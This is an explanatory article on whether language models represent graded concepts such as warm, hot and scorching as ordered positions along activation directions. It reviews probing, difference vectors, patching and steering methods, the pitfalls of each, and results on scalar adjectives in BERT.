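# Graded and ordinal concepts as positions along directions in language model representations

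## Graded concepts and directions in a language model

Warm, hot and scorching name increasing degrees of temperature. Many other concepts also come in degrees, such as how bad a meal was (poor, bad, terrible), how often something happens (rarely, often, always), how big an animal is, and how late in history a person was born. A language model, a neural network trained to predict text, converts words into long lists of numbers and computes with those. Researchers who study the inside of these models ask whether the numbers preserve the order of such concepts in the simplest way, with warm, hot and scorching as successive points along a single axis.

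If a language model represents degrees of a concept as positions along a direction, anyone with access to its activations could use simple arithmetic to read how hot, bad or frequent something is in the model's representation. They might also be able to raise or lower the degree by moving the activation along that direction.

### Activations, directions and projections

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and updates that vector in a series of steps called layers. The updates draw on other tokens in the text, so "hot" at the end of "the soup is hot" and "hot" at the end of "the topic is hot" end up with different vectors. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. One of the models Heinzerling and Inui (2024) studied in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties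 in Language Models* is Meta's Llama 2 13B, where an activation has 5,120 numbers.

An activation is a list of numbers and can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction is an arrow of length one in the same space, which researchers use as the axis for a concept. The projection of an activation onto a direction is their dot product, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. This sum is the activation's position along the axis.

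Suppose activations had only two numbers, and take the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

| Word | Activation | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| warm | (2, 1) | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 |
| hot | (1, 3) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3 |
| scorching | (6, 3) | 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 6 |

The projection puts the words in the right order. Neither number in the activation does this by itself, because hot falls below warm on the first and ties with scorching on the second. The three points do not lie on a straight line, so they also differ at right angles to the axis, and the projection discards those differences. In a real model, the discarded part has thousands of dimensions, which can hold grammar, topic and other information about the token.

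### Order, spacing and yes-or-no concepts

The positions 2, 3 and 6 are in the right order, but the gaps between them may not mean anything. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing information. On an ordinal scale, only the order matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of Mohs hardness, which ranks minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest), although equal differences in the numbers do not stand for equal differences in hardness. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences in the numbers stand for equal differences in temperature, but 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30 because the zero is arbitrary.

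By Stevens's test, a scale is not an interval scale if it still serves its purpose after someone squares all its values. If warm, hot and scorching are at 2, 3 and 6, squaring moves them to 4, 9 and 36. The order stays the same, but the gap from hot to scorching grows from 3 times the gap from warm to hot to 5.4 times. This doesn't matter if the only claim was about order. The right spacing for words is often unclear, whereas birth years have a true spacing that we can check a model against.

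A yes-or-no concept, such as whether an argument is valid or whether a sentence is in French, needs only two classes and a cut-off between them.

### How words divide a scale

Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2020), in *BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous*, ranked adjectives from three collections of scales. In one collection, full scales such as horrible to awesome were split into half-scales, here horrible to bad and good to awesome, based on word patterns in a large body of text. A word's polarity is the side it falls on, and its intensity is how far it lies from the middle. Horrible and awesome have opposite polarity but similar intensity, so they would be at opposite ends of a sentiment axis but close together on an axis of pure intensity.

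A word can also belong to more than one scale. Garí Soler and Apidianaki point out that "hot" comes between "warm" and "scalding" for a drink, and between "pretty" and "sexy" for a person.

Whether something counts as tall depends on the comparison. Erik may be tall for a human being but not next to a redwood. *Gradable Adjectives Denote Measure Functions, Not Partial Functions* (Kennedy, 1999) sets out the usual analysis, in which a scale is an ordered set of degrees and "Erik is tall" is true when Erik's height reaches a standard that the context supplies. The noun also helps set the standard, so a short tower is much taller than a tall child. A model's position for "tall" might therefore follow either of two scales, height in metres or height relative to the kind of thing described.

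Linguists have disagreed about whether the meaning of such words involves degrees. Kennedy discusses a rival account, which Klein set out in the 1980s, building on work by Kamp from 1975. On this account, an adjective such as "tall" only sorts the things in a given context into those that count as tall, those that do not, and an undecided middle. An order arises only because the cutoff can move between contexts, under the rule that if Erik counts as tall, so does everybody taller. Kennedy objects that this cannot explain why "Alice is shorter than Carmen is tall" sounds odd, and concludes that degrees are needed. On both accounts, a change of context moves the standard but does not change the order.

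### The linear representation hypothesis

Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, describe the linear representation hypothesis as the idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a model's representation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found the phrase in a 1976 paper on human cognition, where it meant that people encode numbers along an imaginary number line. Number is a graded concept, but most of the recent work concerns concepts that are not graded.

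The version that became popular in 2022 treats an activation as a sum of directions, one for each feature (some property of the input), with each direction multiplied by how active its feature is. Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind that version, later wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that it had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. The second claim, which Olah considers the deeper one, means that features combine by addition and that a feature grows more intense by scaling.

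How strongly a feature is present can differ from the degree it has. A sentence about lukewarm bathwater can be entirely about temperature, even though the temperature it describes is moderate. Models may still represent degree by scaling, with scorching as hot multiplied by a larger number. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) use a formula that separates presence from degree, with one number for a feature's presence and a further value for, say, the hue of a colour. They read the standard hypothesis as covering only presence or absence.

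The formal definition has the same limit. Park and colleagues based it on pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as male and female. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025), a concept has a direction v if subtracting one word's vector from the other's gives αv, with α > 0, for every such pair. The multiple α may vary from pair to pair, and the definition doesn't tie it to a degree. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) uses a simpler method that is common in practice. It takes the average activation for one class, such as valid arguments, and subtracts the average for the other.

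A direction of this kind can separate two classes perfectly and still scramble the degrees inside them. Here is an invented case with five temperature words, from coldest to hottest:

| Word | Position |
|---|---|
| freezing | −2 |
| chilly | −3 |
| warm | 3 |
| hot | 2 |
| scorching | 2.5 |

A cut-off at zero correctly classifies all five words as cold or warm, but warm comes out as the hottest word and freezing as milder than chilly. Spearman's rank correlation, which measures agreement between two orderings from −1 to 1, is still a fairly high 0.6 over the whole scale, because every cold word lies below every warm one. Among warm, hot and scorching alone, it is −0.5. The main reason to test half-scales is that a direction can score well on the full scale by separating cold words from warm ones, even if it orders the words within each half incorrectly.

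The text models write can also reflect the side of a graded preference more reliably than its degree. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) examined conventional pairings such as "bread and butter". The models reliably favoured the conventional order, but matched the strength of the convention less consistently.

### Monotonic representation

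Heinzerling and Inui saw the gap in the case of numeric facts such as birth years, and added order to the definition. Take three people h, i and j with birth years qₕ > qᵢ > qⱼ and activations xₕ, xᵢ and xⱼ. The representation is monotonic if there is a vector u such that

xₕ − xⱼ = αₕⱼu and xᵢ − xⱼ = αᵢⱼu, with αₕⱼ > αᵢⱼ > 0.

The three people's activations lie on a straight line in the direction u, ordered from the person born first to the person born last. This claim is ordinal in Stevens's sense because it doesn't specify the distances between them.

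Taken literally, the definition requires all the activations to lie on one straight line. The two-number example above fails this test because the step from warm to hot, (−1, 2), and the step from warm to scorching, (4, 2), point in different directions. Activations in a real model encode too much besides the year of birth to pass it exactly. Experiments usually check only that a higher degree has a higher projection onto the axis, u·xₕ > u·xᵢ > u·xⱼ, and ignore differences at right angles to it. Warm, hot and scorching pass this looser test, with projections of 2, 3 and 6, and the term "monotonic representation" is most useful in this looser sense.

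### Four claims about an ordered direction

"The model represents temperature along a direction" can mean several things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that one can read the order from the activations. This shows little by itself, because with thousands of numbers per activation and only five words, some direction will almost always put the words in any chosen order, including a wrong one. The claim becomes interesting when a direction found with some words also correctly orders other words. Heinzerling and Inui make the related point that one can, in principle, extract from a prompt's activations anything one can extract from the prompt itself, so the ease of extraction is what matters.

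A stronger claim is that the positions reflect degree rather than something correlated with it, such as polarity or word frequency. Garí Soler and Apidianaki found that the mildest adjective was more common than the most extreme one in 75% of their scales, so a direction that tracked only rarity would order many scales correctly. A still stronger claim is that the spacing between positions is also correct, which has to be tested against an outside measure such as human ratings or the actual years.

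One direction may not be enough to represent a graded concept. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) stress in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a linear representation can have more than one dimension, and Heinzerling and Inui themselves use "direction" for subspaces of several dimensions. In some models, the days of the week lie on a circle, which no single axis can capture. Values can also lie along a curve. Modell and colleagues show that a projection may still recover the value from an arc, so a successful projection does not prove that the underlying shape is straight. Even if each scale has a single axis, different scales need not share the same one. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) reports separate subspaces for size words, digits and months.

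The strongest claim is that the model uses the position when it produces its output. This can be true without the previous claim, since a model could use an order spread over several dimensions. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it, and note that reading a property from activations shows only that the representation has formed. *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* (2026) gives an example from models that process images as well as text. With a suitable prompt, a linear readout recovered ordered labels with rank correlations of at least 0.756 in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, but the models' answers still got degrees wrong. Showing use requires changing the position and checking whether the output changes with it, a little for a small shift and more for a large one.

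The best direction for reading a concept may also differ from the best direction for changing it. Yao and colleagues point out that the two are different mathematical objects, although both are lists of numbers of the same length. If we double the first number in every activation, the first number of a difference between two activations also doubles, but the first weight of a readout must be halved to give the same result.

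### Layers and contexts

Each of the four claims may hold in some settings and not in others. Lee and colleagues argue that a statement about linear representation is only well defined for a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. In the studies they survey, reading and steering tend to work best in the middle layers, whereas the mathematical arguments for expecting linear structure apply to the last layer. Nobody has a settled explanation for this mismatch.

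The definition of the feature can matter just as much. In a small model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished black pieces from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. A search for height in metres could similarly fail in a model that represents how tall something is for its kind.

Even the wording of the prompt can affect the result. On one dataset in *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs*, the rank correlation was between 0.255 and 0.365 with a neutral prompt and rose to about 0.76 when the prompt spelled out the scale. A poor result in one context is therefore weak evidence that a model has no ordered representation of the concept, and a good result may be partly due to the wording of the prompt.

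## How an ordered direction is found and tested

Researchers use several methods to find directions, which differ in what information about the words each method requires beforehand. Different methods can produce different orders from the same activations.

### Ways to find a direction

The simplest direction is a difference vector. Garí Soler and Apidianaki built one from BERT, a Google language model from 2018. For each scale, they subtracted the activation for the mildest adjective from the activation for the most extreme one, such as gorgeous minus pretty. They did this in ten sentences per scale, changing only the adjective, and averaged the differences over sentences and then over scales. The subtraction should cancel what the two words share, beauty in this example, and leave the difference in intensity. The same idea applies to groups, where the average activation of one class is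 subtracted from that of another.

Principal component analysis uses no labels. The first principal component is the unit vector v for which the projections v·x vary most, so it finds a scale only if degree is the main way the activations differ. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, made this more likely by averaging all activations with the same value, such as those for all brackets at nesting depth three, and then finding the principal components of those averages. They caution that the averages may lie close to a line even if the individual activations do not.

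A linear probe uses the degree yᵢ of every word. It chooses weights w and a constant b to minimise

Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ|w|².

This is ordinary least squares when λ = 0 and ridge regression, which penalises large weights, when λ > 0. For two classes, researchers usually fit a logistic regression instead. In each case, the direction is w divided by its length.

Partial least squares also uses the degrees, but looks for directions along which activations and degrees vary together. Its first direction is proportional to Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)(xᵢ − x̄), where ȳ and x̄ are averages. Each word is weighted by how far its degree is from the average, and if the only degrees are 0 and 1, the direction is that of the difference between the two class averages. With k directions as the columns of a matrix W, the method approximates the activations X by XWPᵀ and the degrees by XWc, so it uses the same k positions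 for both. Heinzerling and Inui preferred it to principal component analysis, which does not let one choose which property to look for. They used the model's own answers as the degrees, not the true values.

A direction can also be learned by intervention. The usual method, distributed alignment search (DAS), repeatedly changes the activation for one input, x_B, so that its position along v matches that of another input, x_A:

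x_B + (v·x_A − v·x_B)v.

Training adjusts v until this change makes the model answer as it would for the other input. DAS therefore selects a direction by its effect on the output, while the other methods select one without running the intervention.

The three invented activations from the earlier example, warm (2, 1), hot (1, 3) and scorching (6, 3), show how far the methods can disagree:

| Method | Direction | warm | hot | scorching |
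|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference vector (scorching minus warm) | (0.89, 0.45) | 2.24 | 2.24 | 6.71 |
| First principal component | (0.99, 0.17) | 2.14 | 1.49 | 6.42 |
| Least-squares probe for degrees 1, 2, 3 | (0.32, 0.95) | 1.58 | 3.16 | 4.74 |

The difference vector places warm and hot at the same position, the principal component reverses them, and only the probe gets the order right. Partial least squares gives the same direction as the difference vector in this example because hot has the average degree and therefore gets no weight.

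The methods often agree much better in a real model. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) compared directions for positive versus negative sentiment in the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The directions from the difference of averages and the logistic probe had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The lowest similarity between any two methods was 0.73, while a random direction had a similarity of at most 0.024 with any of them. The methods may still disagree about degrees of sentiment within each class.

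### Measuring order

Take the scale never, rarely, sometimes, often, always. Five words form ten pairs, and pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that a direction puts in the right order. Kendall's tau is the number of correct pairs minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of pairs. Without ties, it is just twice the pairwise accuracy minus one. Spearman's rho uses the distance d between each word's true rank and its rank along the direction. For n words without ties,

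ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

| Order along the direction | Pairwise accuracy | Kendall's tau | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| never, sometimes, rarely, often, always | 90% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| always, never, rarely, sometimes, often | 60% | 0.2 | 0 |

In the second row, one word is badly misplaced. Rho drops to zero because it squares the distances, but most pairs are still in the correct order. A pairwise accuracy of 60% is only 10 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

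Ties complicate all three measures because people sometimes judge two adjectives equally intense, but the adjectives' projections are almost never exactly equal. In one of Garí Soler and Apidianaki's collections, 44% of the scales contain such ties.

None of these measures depends on spacing. To account for spacing, researchers often use R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared prediction errors to the sum of squared deviations from the average. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse.

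### Why a perfect fit can mean little

The probe was guaranteed to succeed with warm, hot and scorching. It can also fit the same three points in the wrong order, hot, scorching, warm. With weights (0.2, −0.9) and a constant of 3.5, it scores hot as exactly 1, scorching as 2 and warm as 3.

This holds for any N points that are affinely independent, which means that the N − 1 differences x₂ − x₁, …, x_N − x₁ are linearly independent. Suppose we want to give the points arbitrary scores s₁, …, s_N. We need a w with

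w·(xᵢ − x₁) = sᵢ − s₁ for i = 2, …, N.

These are N − 1 independent equations, and w has at least N − 1 free components, so there is always a solution. The constant b then sets the score of the first point. Because the scores were arbitrary, a linear probe can put the points in any of the N! possible orders, which is 120 for five words. Activations have thousands of dimensions, more than enough for this. As expected, *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) found that a probe for 26 numbers fitted perfectly at every layer.

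A perfect fit is harder to get with fewer dimensions. If five words lie in a plane and we rotate an axis through a full circle, each of the ten pairs changes order twice, so at most 20 of the 120 possible orders appear. Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues (2021), in *Permutations of point sets in $\mathbb{R}^d$*, discuss a related theorem by Good and Tideman about ranking points by their distance from a movable viewpoint. Under this theorem, five points can be ranked in at most 46 orders in a plane and in all 120 in four dimensions.

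Even a method that uses no labels can find a perfect order by chance if it is tried often enough. Suppose four words are equally far apart in activation space. A random direction then produces each of their 24 orders with the same probability. Researchers usually accept the reverse order too, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the chance of success is 2/24, or 1/12. Someone who checks three components in each of 24 layers has 72 tries. If these were independent, the chance of at least one perfect order would be 1 − (11/12)⁷² ≈ 99.8%. For five words it would still be about 70%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the effective number of tries is smaller, but nobody knows in advance by how much.

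Three-word scales have a further trap. Let a be the activation for the mildest word, c that for the most extreme, and b that for any third word. Suppose all three have length r and every pair has the same dot product s, which is less than r². Along the difference vector c − a, up to a common factor, their positions are

- a: (c − a)·a = s − r²
- b: (c − a)·b = s − s = 0
- c: (c − a)·c = r² − s.

Suppose the vectors for two end words have length one, and the direction runs from one to the other. A third word that is equally similar to both falls exactly midway along that direction, whatever it means. With "warm" and "scorching" as the ends, "Tuesday" would pass as the middle degree of heat just as well as "hot" if it were equally similar to both. A word can also fall between the ends without being equally similar to them. If the end words have a dot product of 0.6, a third word falls between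 them as long as its dot products with the two ends differ by less than 0.4.

A longer scale only partly solves this. Suppose a scale has five words and the axis is built from the two end words. The three middle words could all fall near the midpoint in random order. Seven of the ten pairs include an end word and would still be ordered correctly. Averaged over the possible random orders, pairwise accuracy would be 85% and rho would be 0.8, even though the direction contained no information about the order of the middle words.

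### Controls

To check that a direction generalizes, researchers can test it on words that weren't used to find it. Tigges and colleagues used 55 of their 85 adjectives to find directions and kept the other 30, along with all the verbs, for testing. The gap between training and test performance can be large. In Bassi and Tomar's study, probes for bracket depth reached at least 99% accuracy on training data but only 53 to 57% on test data, where chance was about 9%.

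Holding out a word from the end of the scale is a stronger test than holding out one from the middle. If all the word vectors have the same length and are equally similar to each other, a least-squares probe assigns the average degree to an unrelated word. A held-out "hot" may therefore land in the middle even if the probe has not found an ordering, while a held-out "scorching" is placed correctly only if it lands beyond every word in the training set. Projecting unrelated words onto the same axis to see where they fall is also a useful check.

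An even stricter test uses whole scales that the method has not seen. Garí Soler and Apidianaki built their direction from one collection of scales and tested it on another. They left out of the first collection every scale whose mildest or most extreme adjective also appeared in the second. If a direction built from beauty and size scales correctly ranks temperature words, it must capture something the scales share. A failure to rank them is less informative, because temperature may have its own direction.

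To measure how well a method does by chance, one can shuffle the degrees among the words and repeat the entire search, including the choice of layer and component. Heinzerling and Inui did this for numeric facts and also tried replacing the activations with random vectors, and neither control gave useful predictions. Shuffling has limited power for very short scales. If a method orders four words perfectly, at least 1 in 12 of the possible shuffles will also give a perfect order when either sign is allowed. Testing several scales together can give much stronger evidence. If the direction and its sign are fixed beforehand, the probability of ordering three independent four-word scales perfectly by chance is 1 in 13,824.

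A direction may pass the shuffling test because it tracks something else, such as word frequency. To check for this, researchers compare the direction with a ranking by frequency alone. *Scalar Adjective Identification and Multilingual Ranking*, a 2021 paper that extends the difference-vector method to several languages, ranks more frequent words as milder in its baseline. For some comparisons, it also ranks words with more dictionary senses as milder. Such baselines can be hard to beat. In one of Garí Soler and Apidianaki's collections, the number of senses alone ordered 66% of pairs correctly, against 74% for their best direction. Cacioli instead looked for the same geometry in 26 nouns matched in frequency to the 26 numbers.

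Choosing the layer also requires data separate from the test set. Garí Soler and Apidianaki report results from BERT's best layer on each test set, which makes the scores somewhat too high. Heinzerling and Inui chose the layer on a development set. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) also selects the layer without the test data, and it uses only training data to set the ridge penalty and find the principal components.

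### What patching and steering add

These controls concern reading the order. Patching and steering test whether the model uses it.

Patching along a direction replaces an activation's position with the position from another input, as in the DAS formula above. With the direction (0.6, 0.8), warm is at 2 and scorching is at 6. Patching scorching's position into warm gives (2, 1) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.4, 4.2), which is at 6, and leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged. Steering instead adds the same multiple αv to every activation. It is simpler to use during text generation, but a large α can move a word's activation far beyond any position that occurs naturally.

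Moving along the direction for a graded concept should change the output by degrees, not just flip it from "terrible" to "great" as it might for a yes-or-no feature. Heinzerling and Inui tested this with 80 steps along each direction, all within the range of positions in their training data, and measured Spearman's rho between the size of the step and the number in the model's answer.

Researchers also need to test other directions for comparison, since a large enough push in any direction may disturb the output. In one of Tigges and colleagues' tests, on Pythia-1.4b, patching along the difference of averages produced 73.9% of the effect of switching the sentiment completely, whereas patching along a random direction produced 0.4%. The random direction is a weaker control than it appears, because patching moves an activation only as far as the two inputs differ along the chosen direction,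 and a random direction captures very little of that difference. If an activation has 4,096 numbers, the typical shift along a random direction is about 1/64 of the full difference. Steering allows a fairer comparison because the random push can be as long as the push along the direction being tested. For patching, a direction found with shuffled labels would be a stricter control.

The choice of measurement after the intervention also matters. Bassi and Tomar found that patching the three main directions of their averages reduced probe accuracy far more than patching random directions did. They point out that this shows where the information is, but not whether the model's output depends on it.

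### Unnatural activations and hidden pathways

The main objection to these experiments is that the changed activation may be one the model would never produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a disc. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, √2 from its centre. Each coordinate is within its normal range, but the combination is not, so limiting the size of the step is only a partial safeguard. In real models, they found that both difference vectors and DAS shifted activations away from the natural distribution. Such a shift is harmless if it does not affect later layers, but it can switch on a pathway that the model does not normally use.

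*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how patching along a single direction can appear to find a concept when it has instead created a route that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose the activations for two inputs differ by D along one direction, which has no effect on the output. A second direction, at right angles to the first, can affect the output, but the activations don't differ along it. Patching along the diagonal between the two directions moves the activation by D/2 along each, and the movement along the second changes the output. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is less likely when patching the activations passed between layers than when patching values inside a layer.

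Training a direction for its effect makes the problem worse. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares learned directions with patching the whole activation, which involves no training. Suppose the inputs differ by Δ = (1, 0), and the output changes by w·Δ with w = (1, 1). Patching everything changes the output by 1. Patching along a unit vector v changes it by (w·v)(v·Δ), which reaches 1.207 when v is halfway between Δ and w. Patching this part has a larger effect than patching everything because the rest of the difference lowers the output by 0.207. If θ is the angle between Δ and w, the largest possible ratio of the two effects is ½(1 + 1/cos θ). The paper found that θ was typically about 80 degrees just before the output on tasks with two possible answers, which gives a ratio of about 3.3.

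At that point in the network, DAS trained with the usual objective typically had 1.6 to 3 times the effect of patching the whole activation, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the whole-activation effect instead, the excess mostly disappeared. The difference of averages, which involves no such training, stayed near the whole-activation effect inside the network. Exaggerated effects are a particular problem for graded concepts because the size of the response is part of the evidence. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the whole-activation effect at the same place beside any learned effect. If patching the whole activation at a place does nothing, they recommend not treating a learned effect there as evidence that the model uses that place.

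A score above 100% can also be partly noise. Tigges and colleagues reported 109.8% for a DAS sentiment direction, on a measure where patching the whole activation scores 100%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code, they got 114.7%, with an uncertainty range of 85.0% to 137.4%, which includes 100%.

It is harder to establish how often hidden pathways mislead researchers in practice, because nobody knows the true mechanism in most models. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways in four language models. These pathways stayed inactive on every normal test prompt. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81 to 100% of DAS's successes worked mainly through the planted pathways, except when every neuron involved stayed within its normal range. The distance between the changed activation and its nearest natural neighbours did not reveal these cases. Successes through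 a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes on this task.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons leaving their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for a subject–verb agreement task when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Their check can miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range but their combination is abnormal, so even the low figures do not rule out hidden pathways.

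## Scalar adjectives such as warm, hot and scorching

Early work on adjectives used static word vectors, which give a word the same list of numbers in every sentence. Kim and de Marneffe (2013), in *Deriving adjectival scales from continuous space word representations*, took their vectors from a recurrent neural network (an older type of language model) trained on 320 million words of broadcast news.

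### Midpoints between opposites

Kim and de Marneffe reasoned that if a straight line leads from one meaning to another, the points along it should stand for meanings in between. The midpoint of two vectors a and b is b + (a − b)/2. For "good" and "best", the word closest to the midpoint was "better", with a cosine similarity of 0.738. They then looked up the closest word at three evenly spaced points between pairs of opposites:

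| Start | One quarter | Halfway | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| furious | angry | unhappy | pleased | happy |
| cold | mild | warm | sticky | hot |
| ugly | nasty | wacky | lovely | gorgeous |

The first row is a plausible scale of happiness, but the other two are less convincing. "Sticky" may come from weather reports, and its cosine similarity to the three-quarter point was only 0.424. For "bad" and "worst", the closest word to the midpoint was "terrible" and the second closest was "great", ahead of "worse". A word may also be close to the midpoint only because it is equally similar to both ends, as on three-word scales.

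Kim and de Marneffe tested their scales on 125 indirect answers to yes-or-no questions, such as "I think she'd be delighted by it" in reply to "Do you think she'd be happy with this book?" They looked up an opposite of the adjective in the question, here "unhappy", and drew a line between the two adjectives. If the adjective in the reply was on the "happy" side of the midpoint, they counted the reply as a yes. This gave the right answer 72.8% of the time, against 60.0% for an earlier method that learned scales from web text. However, the rule only uses the side of the midpoint, so it tests polarity more than degree. It also draws a new axis for every question, so it doesn't test whether different scales share an axis.

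### A single intensity vector in BERT

Garí Soler and Apidianaki looked for one direction that would order the adjectives on every scale. They used three collections of half-scales that people had ranked by intensity:

| Collection | Half-scales | Pairs of adjectives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeMelo | 87 | 548 | soft, quiet, inaudible, silent |
| Crowd | 79 | 330 | fine, remarkable, spectacular |
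| Wilkinson | 21 | 61 | damp, moist, wet |

To find sentences that suit every adjective on a scale, they collected 1,000 sentences per adjective from a web corpus and swapped in the other adjectives. Some swaps produce nonsense, like "false software such as viruses" from "deceptive software such as viruses", so they removed sentences that present one thing as a kind of another. A separate model then scored how well each adjective fitted each remaining sentence, and they kept the ten sentences per scale with the most even scores.

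They used these sentences to compute v, the averaged difference vector described earlier, and ranked adjectives by cosine similarity to it (the projection onto v divided by the length of the activation). Ranking by dot product gave very similar results.

The table gives pairwise accuracy for a vector built from DeMelo. Word2vec is a set of static vectors trained on news text.

| Method | Crowd | Wilkinson |
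|---|---|---|
| BERT intensity vector | 0.739 | 0.918 |
| word2vec intensity vector | 0.657 | 0.787 |
| Rarer word ranked as more intense | 0.606 | 0.754 |
| Word with fewer senses ranked as more intense | 0.658 | 0.721 |

BERT clearly outperforms the alternatives, although the Wilkinson dataset is so small that accuracies of 0.918 and 0.754 differ by only ten pairs (56 correct versus 46). The word2vec vector does no better on the Crowd dataset than counting dictionary senses.

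The results on DeMelo were weaker. A vector built from Crowd scored 0.646 and one built from Wilkinson 0.584, while word frequency scored 0.575. An earlier method that combined text patterns, a sentiment dictionary and paraphrases scored 0.653. The many ties in DeMelo partly explain the weaker results. When Garí Soler and Apidianaki counted two adjectives as tied if their cosine similarities to v differed by less than 0.01, Kendall's tau on DeMelo rose from 0.431 to 0.452, but pairwise accuracy fell slightly, to 0.644. A fixed threshold evidently does not find the pairs that people consider equal.

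### Vectors from one pair of words

The method needs surprisingly little data. Garí Soler and Apidianaki also built vectors from "awesome" minus "good" alone, from "horrible" minus "bad" alone, and from five pairs that added ancient–old, gorgeous–pretty and hideous–ugly:

| Words subtracted | BERT, DeMelo | BERT, Crowd | word2vec, DeMelo | word2vec, Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| awesome − good | 0.653 | 0.709 | 0.602 | 0.624 |
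| horrible − bad | 0.611 | 0.648 | 0.613 | 0.661 |
| five pairs | 0.650 | 0.700 | 0.641 | 0.688 |

The vector built from "awesome" and "good" orders 65% of the DeMelo pairs correctly, despite the ties, which suggests that it contains something positive and negative scales share, in addition to how positive a word is. A vector that measured only positivity would order positive half-scales correctly but reverse negative ones, since "horrible" is less positive than "bad". It should get only about half of the pairs right, because about half of the DeMelo adjectives listed in sentiment dictionaries are negative.

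It is less clear why "horrible" minus "bad" works worse than "awesome" minus "good" in BERT. Garí Soler and Apidianaki suggest that BERT represents common words better. In Google's word counts, "good" appears 276 million times and "bad" 65 million, while "awesome" appears 10 million times and "horrible" 4 million. They concede that frequency does not explain why the negative pair works better in word2vec.

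### Indirect answers again

Garí Soler and Apidianaki also tried their vectors on 123 of the indirect answers. They predicted yes if the adjective in the reply was at least as intense as the one in the question, and reversed the prediction if the reply contained a negation. For example, they predicted yes when the reply to "Was it a good ad?" was "It was a great ad". The best vector, built from Wilkinson, was right 74.0% of the time, compared with at most 66.7% for the word2vec vectors and 59.3% for word frequency.

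The baseline for these accuracies is always answering yes, which is right 69.1% of the time. The best vector got 91 answers right, and the baseline got 85. The gap is much larger on the F-score, which here gives equal weight to recognising yes and no. The vector scored 0.725 and the baseline scored 0.409.

The test is also an odd way to evaluate a measure of pure intensity. In one exchange, a speaker asks whether something is a good idea and is told that it is terrible. "Terrible" is more intense than "good", so a vector that ignored polarity would wrongly lead to the answer yes. Success on such questions would mean that the vector contains some information about polarity.

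### Is the vector pure and general?

Garí Soler and Apidianaki concluded that their vector is "a pure and general representation of intensity" that can rank adjectives from any scale. In support, they noted that it beat a simpler method that ranked the other adjectives on a scale by their similarity to the most extreme one. That method scored 0.646 on Crowd and 0.913 on Wilkinson, so the vector had a clear advantage only on Crowd. The comparison is also inexact because the simpler method cannot rank the most extreme adjective.

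The evidence that the vector is general is better. The vector transfers successfully from DeMelo to Crowd and Wilkinson, which suggests that the scales have something in common. If 87 scales each had their own direction, at right angles to all the others, the average of these directions would have a cosine similarity of 1/√87, or about 0.11, with each of them. This could be enough to rank the adjectives on those 87 scales, but not those on a new scale with its own perpendicular direction, because the average would be at right angles to that direction too.

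It is unclear how widely adjective scales share a direction. Two collections can contain scales for the same property even if the scales have no end words in common. A stricter test would leave out all scales for one property, such as temperature, and then rank words for that property. This test could fail, because a small transformer trained on comparisons kept size words, digits and months in separate subspaces.

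The scales may share more than intensity. *Scalar Adjective Identification and Multilingual Ranking* tested whether an intensity vector could separate 443 scalar adjectives from 443 relational ones, such as "wooden" and "chemical", which do not come in degrees. The test assumed that relational adjectives would be roughly at right angles to the vector and that scalar adjectives would point along it or against it. The vector classified only 54.9% of the adjectives correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Word frequency reached 66.9%, and a classifier trained on the whole activation reached 94.6%, so BERT represents the distinction, but the intensity vector captures little of it.

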